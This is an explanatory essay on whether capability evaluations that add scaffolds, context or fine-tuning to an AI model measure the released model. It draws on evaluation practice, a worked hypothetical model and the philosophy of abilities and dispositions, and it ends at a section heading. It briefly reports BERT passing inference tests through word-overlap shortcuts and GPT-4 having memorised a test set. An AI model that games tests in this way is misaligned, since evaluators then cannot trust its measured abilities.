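# Do capability evaluations under added scaffolds or fine-tunes measure the same model?

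## What is tested when an AI model is evaluated?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software faults, and grade the results. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, some to compare models and some to find out whether a model could help a person do serious harm. Evaluators often add something to the model first, such as tools, documents in its input or further training on similar tasks, and then conclude that the released model would succeed if someone made the same addition. This conclusion is a counterfactual capability claim. Whether it is about the released model or a different system that the evaluators built from it depends partly on what a test of a model measures.

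The models in question are mostly large language models, neural networks that take in text and continue it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training sets these numbers, called *weights*, which then determine how the network turns input into output. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out that weights produce nothing without an *architecture*, the exact specification of the operations that apply them. They define an AI model as the weights and the architecture together. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface that passes input in and output out, and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, evaluators can only test a model inside a system, because they need an interface to send it questions and receive its answers.

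### One question, from text to score

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how evaluation software handles multiple-choice tests, includes this chemistry question: "In which form does silicon most commonly occur in nature?" The options are (A) metallic element, (B) sulfide, (C) fluoride and (D) oxide, and the right answer is D.

The evaluator starts by putting the question into a template, a fixed wording that sets out the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, compared four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found a different template in each. Only two include an instruction to reason step by step. Some of the libraries also send a *system prompt*, which is text that a developer or operator places ahead of the user's message, usually as standing instructions. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant", but it can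 affect a model's responses a good deal. When Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested a new model in June 2026, some responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt of its chat service, without changing the model's weights.

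Next a *tokenizer* cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the letter D is token 35, but D with a space before it is token 423. An evaluator who ends the prompt with "Answer:" and checks which letter is most probable has to choose whether to include the space. *Mind the Gap* tested 15 models both ways on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. With the bare letter, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with 82.3%, ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with 81.9%. With the space included, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. The effect shrinks when a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gain from the space fell from about 2.5 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 0.5.

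The token numbers then go through the network. The output is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts them into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. The weights and architecture produce only these scores, which an evaluator can't yet mark as right or wrong. *Challenges in LM Evaluation* (2024), a tutorial for a machine-learning conference, lists several ways to get an answer that can be graded. The evaluator can compute the probability of each candidate answer and choose the most probable, as with the four letters above. Or software can build a written answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text, and running the network again.

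Picking tokens in this way is called *sampling*, and its main setting is the temperature, T. The software divides every score by T before it applies the formula, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. If D's score is 1 higher than C's, D is about 2.7 times as likely as C at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. The four libraries that Epoch AI compared have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Such choices do not always matter. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test was small, and repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much.

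A model's measured capabilities can also depend on who hosts it. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because they limit input length or store the weights at lower precision. Epoch AI found a case where the host never correctly received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so all three levels gave the same performance.

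The silicon question needs a single answer. Repairing a fault in a large program usually takes many steps, and for such tasks evaluators use a *scaffold* (many authors write "harness"), software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. The model produces text in an agreed format that stands for an action, such as a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the text and calls the network again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write each step as

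aₜ ~ π_θ( · | c(sₜ))

where sₜ is everything that has accumulated by step t, c(sₜ) is the part of it that the scaffold passes on as input, θ stands for the weights, and aₜ is the output, which the software draws from the resulting probabilities. The network has no access to sₜ itself and no memory of earlier steps beyond what the scaffold puts back into the input. The scaffold's rules also determine what happens after an error, what to cut when the text grows too long, and when to stop. Two scaffolds therefore send different inputs through the same weights, and scores can differ by tens of percentage points as a result.

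Scaffolds also differ in how much of a task they leave to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one extreme in which the scaffold performs every critical step and the model only fills slots in a template. At the other extreme, the model has to do everything, including submitting the results. When the model only fills slots, good and bad models can get the same score because they have so few chances to make mistakes.

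The last component is the *grader*, the procedure that scores the output. For the silicon question, a few lines of code can check for a D. Software repairs need more extensive checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how SWE-bench Verified, a test built on real faults in Python projects, grades repairs by running each project's test suite. A repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that passed before. Graders can reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because its solution used a loophole in the booking policy, although Anthropic thought the result was better for the customer than the expected one.

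A model's score also depends on how evaluators count attempts. If a model succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Evaluators use both kinds of figure, and both are valid.

An evaluation scores a *configuration*, meaning a model together with everything that surrounds it in one particular test. Zhang and colleagues object that published results usually name the model and leave out the rest. Sometimes one name covers more than one set of weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 has the same weights but additional classifiers, programs that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a cybersecurity classifier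 detects one, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. R&D World (2026) lists the scores from Anthropic's system card. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair, Mythos 5 reached 80.3 and Fable 5 reached 80.0; on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of technical tasks on a command line, the scores were 88.0 and 84.3. On cybersecurity tests Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 handles most of those requests.

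### Additions that change the weights and additions that do not

An *addition* is anything evaluators supply to a model for a test. Disputes about counterfactual capability claims mostly concern scaffolds, extra context and fine-tuning.

Adding a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. Neither does adding context, which is more text in the input, such as worked examples, a manual, search results or project notes. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training an already trained model further. The trainer supplies examples with the desired output, measures how improbable the network made that output, and shifts the weights slightly to make it more probable. After many such steps, the effect of the examples remains in the weights even when the trainer removes the examples.

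Fine-tuning does not have to change the original file, however. An *adapter* is a small set of trained weights attached to a frozen model, whose own weights stay fixed. One common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a large table of weights W fixed and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The network then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A user can keep the adapter as a separate, removable file or add BA to W permanently. The outputs are the same either way, apart from rounding, so the same training can appear as an add-on or as a new set of weights.

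Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model because adapters consist of trained weights and do nothing on their own. Their definition excludes system prompts, temperature settings and document databases. By contrast, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) follows its main dataset in treating GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. There are several rival rules for when two models count as the same.

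### Capability, performance, elicitation and teaching

*Performance* is what a configuration achieved in a given test. *Capability* is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in that test. A model that reliably gives the right answer about silicon in a format the grader does not recognise has the capability but scores zero. NAAIMES warns that evaluators may underestimate a model whose capabilities do not appear under default settings.

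*Elicitation* means getting a model to show a capability it already has, and *teaching* means giving it one it did not have. The two are hard to distinguish in practice. NAAIMES defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities, which seems to cover both. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper on what models absorb from training data, points out that a model with a hidden capability and a model without it can get the same score before fine-tuning, and that accuracy can rise with more data in either case.

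### A hypothetical model, R

Suppose an evaluator tests a hypothetical model, R, on 100 software bugs. The evaluator first gives R only a written description of each bug and grades its single reply with the project's test suite. R fixes 12 of the bugs. The evaluator then tries three additions, applying each separately to R as released.

| Configuration | Weights | Faults repaired, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
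| Problem text alone | As released | 12 |
| Problem text, with a tool loop | As released | 58 |
| Problem text, after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved repairs | Changed | 61 |
| Problem text, with the project's own notes in the prompt | As released | 70 |

Each of these scores depends on more than R's original weights, so it is unclear which one describes R. The 12 was measured with the fewest additions, but it still depends on a template, a temperature and a grader, and hardly anyone would use R for repairs in that way. The 58 and the 70 come from R's own weights, but in the tool loop R received error messages from code that the scaffold ran, and the project's notes may have contained part of the solution. The 61 comes from different weights, or from the old ones plus an adapter. The 1,000 examples may have taught R how to repair software, or they may only have got it to write its repairs in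 the expected format.

Hardy and colleagues argue that evaluators have to first choose what they are measuring. A company that plans to run R inside this tool loop wants to know how the two perform together, so a good fit between them is a benefit. The same fit is a source of error for someone who wants to rank R against other models regardless of scaffold. By this argument, the company should look at the 58. The argument is less helpful to an official who has to judge R itself before its weights are made public, because anyone who downloads them could make any or all of the three additions.

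## What does it mean to say a model could do a task?

When people say that a model could do a task, they often leave open what help it may have, what that help may cost and how often it has to succeed. A complete claim has this form:

*S can do T if some addition E, from an allowed set and within a budget, brings the success rate of S with E to at least p.*

S is the subject of the claim, such as a released model, and T is a set of tasks together with a way of grading them. The allowed set might contain scaffolds but no fine-tuning, for example. The budget limits money, computing power, time or expert labour. If A stands for the allowed set and b for the budget, the condition is

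there is an E in A with cost(E) ≤ b and success(S + E, T) ≥ p

The hypothetical model R repaired 12 of 100 software bugs from the problem text alone, 58 with a tool loop, 61 after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved repairs and 70 with the project's notes. Whether R can repair these bugs depends on how one fills in the form:

| Allowed additions | Required success rate | Best result so far | Can R do it? |
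|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% | No |
| This particular tool loop | 40% | 58% | Yes |
| Any tool loop | 80% | 58% | Unknown |
| Tool loops, training on up to 1,000 repairs and project notes, alone or combined | 80% | 70% | Unknown |

One addition that works is enough to show that a model could do a task. The tool loop took R past 40%, so R can reach 40% with a tool loop, even if other loops do worse. Showing that R can't do a task means ruling out every allowed addition. If the evaluator allows none, one test is enough. If R may have any mix of the three additions, there are eight configurations, and the evaluator has tested only four. Each addition also has more versions than anyone could test. Another loop might keep more of the error messages, and another 1,000 training examples might suit R better. An evaluator who reports that R can't reach 80% has found only that R reached at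 most 70% in the versions tested, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how extensive the search was.

To prove the claim, an evaluator has to find an addition that brings the model's success rate to p, which takes more than one right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. We wouldn't say that he has the ability to hit it. If the claim is about bugs of this kind in general, even 58 successes in 100 could be partly luck, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well in about 7% of such tests.

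The allowed set needs limits too. If it included a file with all the finished repairs, a program that only copies text would count as able to repair every bug.

### Right answers without the ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most people who work with these models hold an existential view, on which a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it does the task reliably. They count everything around the network as background conditions, including the tokenizer, sampling settings, prompt and any scaffold, and treat only the weights and architecture as the model. They reject the existential view because a model can reliably get the right answers while doing something other than the task.

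This happens in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well on deciding whether one statement follows from others, largely by using three shortcuts. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4 had memorised much of a dataset that researchers used to test reasoning about cause and effect.

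Harding and Sharadin's simplest example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add. The existential view requires reliable success, which one right answer doesn't show. But they count any procedure that turns a task into an input as a prompting strategy, so a short program that adds each pair of numbers and writes the sum into the prompt ("output 91" for 45 and 46) would qualify. The model would then be right nearly every time, and on the existential view it could add.

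They therefore propose a *conditional analysis*, which defines ability with an "if". A model can do a task when there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds if it tries. A model tries to add, for example, when addition is the best explanation of its output. Trying in this sense doesn't require a will or an intention.

To find out whether it is, they suggest changing the input. If the model is adding, its output should change when the numbers change, and should stay the same when only the wording does. The results one would expect are:

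| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Is the model adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The same, after "Whatever I ask, output 57" | 57 | 57 | No |
| The same, after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Random | Random | No |

The same test could show how R uses the project's notes. The evaluator could alter a bug so that the fix in the notes no longer works. If R still writes that fix, it is copying. The evaluator could also rename some variables, and this shouldn't change what R's repair does. The published test requires exactly the same output after an irrelevant change. That requirement suits arithmetic better than code, because two different repairs can be equally good.

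When a model is tested with a scaffold, the point at which the evaluator changes the input matters. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24 before the prompt-writing program runs, the program writes "output 58", the model outputs 58, and the model appears to be adding. To show that the model is only following the instruction, the evaluator has to change the question in the finished prompt and leave the instruction alone. This is harder in a tool loop, because the tools run between one output of the model and the next.

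Harding and Sharadin accept that their test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. They think evaluators may sometimes have to examine the computation inside the network.

Their full procedure is to run many tasks under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and check how often the rest succeed. Suppose that R, given only the problem text, wrote code for just 30 of the 100 bugs and described the other 70 in words. Then

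success rate = share attempted × success rate when attempting = 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

and the 40% is what counts for R's ability. In their view, worked examples in a prompt mostly raise the share of attempts, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the success rate of those attempts. The 40% could mislead, though, if R attempted only the easiest bugs. Harding and Sharadin likewise warn against conclusions about tasks that a model attempts only in a narrow range of cases.

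The condition about trying makes it harder to prove that a model has an ability, since some successes no longer count, but it does little to help prove that a model lacks one. Under their procedure, one suitable set of background conditions is enough to show an ability, and a model lacks the ability only if no such set exists. Evaluators can't confirm that by testing, because they can try only some of the possible sets.

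### How success changes with difficulty

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, doubt that an average score measures a capability at all. They compare averaging scores to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight objects: some tubes of unknown liquid with a single mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the objects react, the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". This number would tend to rise with hotter tea, but it also depends on which objects happened to be used.

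They treat a capability as a *disposition*, a property that consists in what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. To measure fragility, one keeps the glass the same and varies the force. To measure a capability, evaluators should likewise keep the system the same and vary the demands of the task. The result is a function,

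Pr(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest, π the relevant features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. (This π has nothing to do with the symbol for a model's output probabilities in the scaffold formula.)

For arithmetic, the relevant features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The evaluator varies these and records how the chance of a correct answer changes. The evaluator could summarize the results as the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds most of the time. Difficulty has to be defined before the test, without looking at the system's results, because otherwise "difficult" would only mean "what this system gets wrong".

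R's scores could hide this kind of pattern. Suppose 40 of the 100 bugs involve a single file and 60 involve several. Without additions, R's 12 successes might all be single-file bugs, so it would repair 30% of those and none of the multi-file bugs. With the tool loop, it might repair 36 single-file bugs (90%) and 22 multi-file bugs (37%). At those rates, on a test with 80 single-file bugs and 20 multi-file bugs, the same R would score 24 without additions and about 79 with the loop.

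A curve also gives evaluators more than a list of failed attempts to support a claim that a system couldn't do a task. If success falls steadily with difficulty, they can estimate how the system would do on untested tasks. Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to assess dangerous tasks this way, by testing harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This needs a good theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI systems, and they acknowledge that no mature one exists. Even with one, evaluators couldn't tell from a curve for R alone what R could do with an addition that nobody has tried.

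Voudouris and colleagues separate demands from incentives. A longer calculation is more demanding, while a prompt that presents a harmful request as justified changes what the system is inclined to do. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish succeeding from trying.

It is less clear whether tools belong to the situation or to the system. Voudouris and colleagues include the availability of tools among the features of a situation that evaluators could vary, but they also hold that a model with tools is a different system from the model alone and so has different capabilities. R's 58 is a point on R's own curve if the tool loop is part of the situation, but on a larger system's curve if the loop is part of the system. They think no choice of subject is right for every purpose, but that evaluators have to state which one they made.

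### Missing equipment, obstacles and outside help

Philosophers distinguish *general* from *specific* abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she can't serve here and now. R is in a similar position in a chat window that can't run code. Counterfactual capability claims are usually about general abilities, so they can be true of a model that would fail in its current product.

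The comparison works only for some additions. A racquet transmits the player's skill but has none of its own. A tool loop that merely runs R's commands is fairly close to a racquet, but one that contains a program for repairing bugs is not. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal constitution, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two exact copies of R therefore have the same narrow abilities, but if only one of them has a tool loop, their wide abilities differ.

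General abilities also differ in how *local* they are, Simon Kittle's term for how narrow a range of circumstances they work in. If R repairs bugs only when the prompt has one exact wording, its ability is very local, but it would still satisfy the general form of the claim, just as an ability that works with almost any prompt would.

Some changes only remove an obstacle. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before it reaches the user. The product as a whole then can't produce harmful text, but they argue that the model inside it keeps its general ability, which the filter *masks*. The standard example of a mask, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is packing material around a fragile glass. The glass wouldn't break if someone struck it, yet it is as fragile as before. Switching off the filter is like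 removing the packing, so the result is about the model that was already inside the product. A user who can't remove the filter may still care only about the product.

Outside help can have the opposite effect and make a thing appear to have a disposition it lacks. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish ends up in pieces, but it isn't fragile. Philosophers call this *mimicking*. A scaffold that leaves the model only slots in a template to fill can similarly make the model appear to have an ability it lacks.

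Lewis and many others hold that dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that they depend only on what a thing is like in itself and on the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick disagrees and gives weight, vulnerability and visibility as examples of extrinsic dispositions. An object weighs less on the Moon although nothing inside it has changed. Sydney Shoemaker gives the similar example of a key that can open his front door until someone replaces the lock. One reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and it still is. Park disputes both McKitrick's definition and her examples.

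The disagreement affects what evaluators can say about R. If extrinsic dispositions exist, R can gain the ability to repair bugs when another company publishes a better tool loop, without any change to its weights. If all dispositions are intrinsic, R was disposed from the start to produce useful commands when given certain kinds of input, and the new loop only makes that disposition useful. Either way, a test from before the new loop no longer covers everything that people can do with R. The intrinsic description seems better suited to evaluating a release, because it stays true in whatever setting the weights are used.

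### Objections to defining ability by trying

Harding and Sharadin's account descends from the much older idea that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) calls the simple version of this idea "almost uncontroversially false".

One difficulty is that people sometimes fail at things they are able to do. A good golfer who misses an easy putt surely has the ability to make it, but it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, because she did try. A defender of the conditional account can answer that she lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. The problem hardly arises for models, because the claim is about a success rate, which allows for failures. But it is hard to say how high the rate has to be. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds, though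 he almost always fails when he tries. Jaster has since proposed that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to act. The proportion required can vary from one ability to another.

The required reliability, p, also depends on the task. An accountant would have little use for a model that adds correctly 90% of the time, but a model that finds one serious security flaw in 1,000 attempts could be very useful to an attacker. Harding and Sharadin agree, and say that for some harmful tasks even one success may be a concern. But p can't be so low that anything passes. They describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random and so has a tiny chance of producing any text.

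A more stubborn problem for the simple analysis is that some people can't even try. Betty is in a coma and can't raise her arm. But if she tried to, she would have to be awake, and then she would raise it, so the analysis wrongly implies that she can. The same problem arises with someone too afraid of spiders to try to touch one.

Michael Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to react to circumstances it can't be in, so Betty has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. But then salt in an unbreakable container wouldn't be soluble, which seems wrong. Vihvelin replies that an ability can be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to reasons, and that Betty lacks some of them. Vetter and Jaster respond with a case where Betty is in a coma that leaves the mechanisms behind these dispositions intact but keeps her from having any mental states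 for them to work on. She has every disposition in the bundle, but she still can't add 279 and 315 in her head. They conclude that having an ability, in one important sense of the word, requires being able to start the action.

For AI models, the corresponding case is a hypothetical model whose safety training works so well that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin would like to say that this model has lost the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They offer an amendment by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, under which there must be some *practically available* action that would lead to success if the model tried it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain what makes an action available. For models that produce only text, Harding and Sharadin suggest that availability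 depends on the total probability of the outputs that would count as the action. Evaluators can estimate this probability, but it changes with the prompt, so they would again have to rule out every prompt to show that an action is never available.

Betty's case may matter less for language models than for people, because a network runs only when someone else gives it an input. If an evaluator wants to know what a person could do with R's weights, that person provides the input, so only R's dispositions matter. If the evaluator wants to know what R will do in a particular product, they also need to know how often R attempts the task.

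### Lewis's analysis, applied to scaffolds and fine-tuning

Sometimes a test creates the property it is supposed to detect. C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire connected to a device that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but until then it is dead, so it lacks the disposition to conduct when touched. Philosophers call such a device a *fink*. A fink can also remove a disposition at the moment of the test.

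Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, dealt with finks by requiring the object to keep the relevant part of its nature during the test. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

*An object x is disposed to respond to s with r if x already has an intrinsic property B such that, if s happened and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r, and the cause would include no other intrinsic property of x.*

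B is the *causal basis* of the disposition. For a fragile glass it might be the molecular structure. The dead wire has no such basis before the conductor touches it. The object has to keep B but not all its intrinsic properties, because a glass that kept them all would never bend or crack, and so would never break.

Masks remain a problem, because a packed glass keeps its structure when struck but still doesn't break. Lewis would rather describe the disposition more fully, as a disposition to break when struck *without packing*. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of ways to defend Lewis's analysis against masks and mimics, and concluded that none succeeds. Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by saying exactly which stimulus and response they mean. For example, an output filter prevents the response if it is defined as a user receiving harmful text, but not if it is defined as the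 network generating that text.

A scaffold easily meets the requirement that R keep B, because R's weights are the obvious basis for its dispositions and the tool loop doesn't change them. R was already disposed to respond this way to the loop's inputs when the developer released it, even if nobody had yet sent it any. The cause may also include things outside R, since Lewis's restriction applies only to the object's own properties. So R as released is disposed to repair many of the 100 bugs when someone puts it in this loop.

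It doesn't follow that R has the ability to repair software. Lewis accepts that, with the Hater nearby, a styrofoam dish is disposed to end up broken when someone strikes it, but he hesitates to call the dish fragile because fragile things break by a certain direct process. He doesn't think every disposition requires one. HIV is lethal, though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. Evaluators have to decide whether "software repair" is more like "fragile" or "lethal", and the answer depends on whether they want working code or information about R itself.

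Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist. People who bother Willie get hurt because he has a very big brother, so the disposition that protects him belongs to his brother. Likewise, if a much weaker model did just as well in the tool loop, the ability to repair bugs would belong to the loop rather than to R. In less extreme cases, it need not belong to only one of them. Lewis allows that two things can each be disposed to respond to the other, and that the pair can have a disposition too. So it may be true both that R can repair bugs when it is in the loop and that R and the loop together can repair bugs.

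Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the weights as a whole can't be the basis that R keeps. The basis could still be something narrower that survives the training, such as a mechanism for finding errors in code. R's 61 repairs could then have come about in several ways:

- R could already repair bugs but rarely gave its answers in the expected format. A suitable prompt would have been enough, and the training only helped to reveal the ability.
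- R had no mechanism for repairing bugs, and the 1,000 examples built one. R was like the dead wire.
- R could find errors but not write the fixes, and the training added what was missing. Lewis discusses a glass that has one of two properties it needs in order to break and gains the other when someone strikes it. He denies that it was fragile before. By the same reasoning, R couldn't repair bugs before the training.
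- R had one way of repairing bugs, but the training replaced it with another. R had the ability both before and after, but the 61 doesn't show the ability that R had at release.

All four could produce the same score, and they can also be hard to tell apart in principle. A glass changes on its way to breaking, and so does a network during fine-tuning. One difference is that the glass bends because of its own structure and the blow, while the solved repairs add information from outside R. The more R's success depends on that information, the weaker the case that R already had the ability.

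Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept its success as indirect evidence about the original if the training took very little computing power. They suggest that the amount of computing power used could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

### The ability to acquire an ability

Someone may be able to learn French without being able to speak it. The general form of the claim can blur this difference when the allowed additions include fine-tuning. If the addition is all of R's original training, a network with R's architecture and random weights becomes R. So unless the amount of fine-tuning is limited, the random network "can" do everything that R can do. A tight limit excludes this case. But Harding and Sharadin see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning a model and training one from the start, so any particular limit is partly a matter of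 choice.

Learning a task with only a little fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model already had the ability. A few examples could teach R a secret code word it had never seen. Fast learning is stronger evidence of existing ability for a task like software repair, which is hard to learn from scratch with 1,000 examples.

How much training R needs is still a fact about R as released. Another model might need 100,000 examples to repair 61 bugs because its weights were different from R's at the start. An official deciding whether R's developer may publish the weights could reasonably care more about how much training R needs than about what R can already do. The accurate claim would then be that, with only a little more training, other people could turn R into a model that repairs bugs.

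The distinction between scaffolds and fine-tuning is harder to apply to adapters. If R is only the original weights, a removable adapter is outside R, and R keeps its whole basis while the adapter is in use, just as it does in a tool loop. Merging the adapter into the weights changes R, although the outputs stay the same. Lewis's analysis can't settle how to classify adapters until someone has decided what counts as part of the model.

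## What makes two models the same model?

Deciding what counts as part of R requires an *identity criterion*, a rule for when two models, or one model at two times, count as the same. At least six are in use, and they often give different results for the same modified model.

### Being the same and being alike

Two new cars from one production line are the same in that they are alike, but one can crash while the other doesn't. Philosophers call this likeness *qualitative identity*. A repainted car looks different but is still the same car, which philosophers call *numerical identity*. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, contrasts a young tree that grows into an oak, which is one plant throughout, with a log that burns to ash, which is a different thing from the log.

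Numerical identity follows three rules. Everything is identical to itself. If A is B, then B is A. And if A is B and B is C, then A is C, a property called *transitivity*. A criterion that breaks any of these rules can't be a criterion of identity, although it may be a good measure of likeness. The right criterion also depends on the kind of thing. Two sets are the same exactly when they have the same elements, but a person who loses a tooth is still the same person.

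A model can run in many places at once. R might run on 1,000 servers, and one copy can crash while the rest carry on. Someone who says that R repaired 12 bugs is referring to R as a *type* rather than to a particular copy, much as people speak of a novel that exists in thousands of printed copies. Harding and Sharadin describe models at this level and leave out the hardware, since people don't normally make claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips. The criteria below define this type differently.

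### Same weights and architecture

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and so do Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues start from definitions by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording has influenced many AI laws and standards. They derive three tests for whether something is part of a model:

- It is a core component that the system needs in order to compute outputs.
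- It has parameters that change during training.
- Those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment.

Weights pass all three tests. A user's prompt fails because it is input, not a component. The network's *activations*, the intermediate results of a single calculation, fail because they don't persist afterwards. System prompts and document databases fail because they have no trained parameters. An adapter passes, even if someone trained it long after the rest of the network.

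Filters are harder to classify. Some consist of fixed rules, while others are trained networks with their own weights. Sun and colleagues eventually reduce their tests for what counts as part of a model to one condition, that the component is made of trained parameters. A trained filter meets this condition. But they also say that trained parts belong to one model only when they work together on a single output and can't do that job separately. A filter that can check any text by itself would then be a second model in the same system.

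The main advantage of this criterion is that anyone with the files can apply it. Software can compute a *hash*, a short code that depends on every digit of a file, and check whether two hashes match. Putting R in a tool loop does not change its hash.

The criterion is very strict, however. Changing one of R's billions of weights in the last decimal place makes a new model, even if nobody could ever notice the difference. Philosophers have had the same trouble with ordinary objects. If an artifact had to keep exactly the same material to remain the same, changing a car's tyres would make it a different car. Sun and colleagues define a model but don't try to say how much change makes a new one.

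Different weights can also compute exactly the same function. The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections changes the file's hash but not the network's outputs. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out also leaves the outputs unchanged. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) calls such changes "laundering" because someone could use them to hide where a model came from. Harding and Sharadin treat identifying a model by its weights and architecture as equivalent to identifying it by the function it computes, but these changes alter the weights without altering the function.

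### Whatever evaluators hold fixed

Harding and Sharadin regard their choice of boundary as largely a matter of convention, to be judged by how well it serves evaluation. Their general principle for making the choice, the *fixed point* perspective, is that a feature of the surrounding software belongs to the model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations of that model.

Harding and Sharadin don't count the tokenizer as part of the model, even though developers train each network with a particular one, because evaluators sometimes vary it. For example, researchers have improved scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles by splitting up the input differently. But Harding and Sharadin think a very complex scaffold, such as one that chains many calls to a network together, can amount to a change of architecture and so create a new model.

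The fixed point principle makes the boundary of a model depend on what evaluators happen to do. Suppose everyone tests R inside the same tool loop for a year. The loop is then part of R. If one evaluator tries R without it, the loop stops being part of R, although nobody has changed R or the loop. Different groups can also hold different things fixed. Outsiders may only be able to reach a commercial model through its maker's filters, while the maker also tests it without them. Under the principle, the outsiders and the maker would be testing different models under one name.

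Complexity also doesn't seem to matter. Evaluators may freely swap an elaborate scaffold but never change a simple prompt template, so the template is the fixed point. The principle works better as advice on comparing scores. If two evaluations used the same template, the template alone can't be why their scores differ.

### Same function and same trustworthiness

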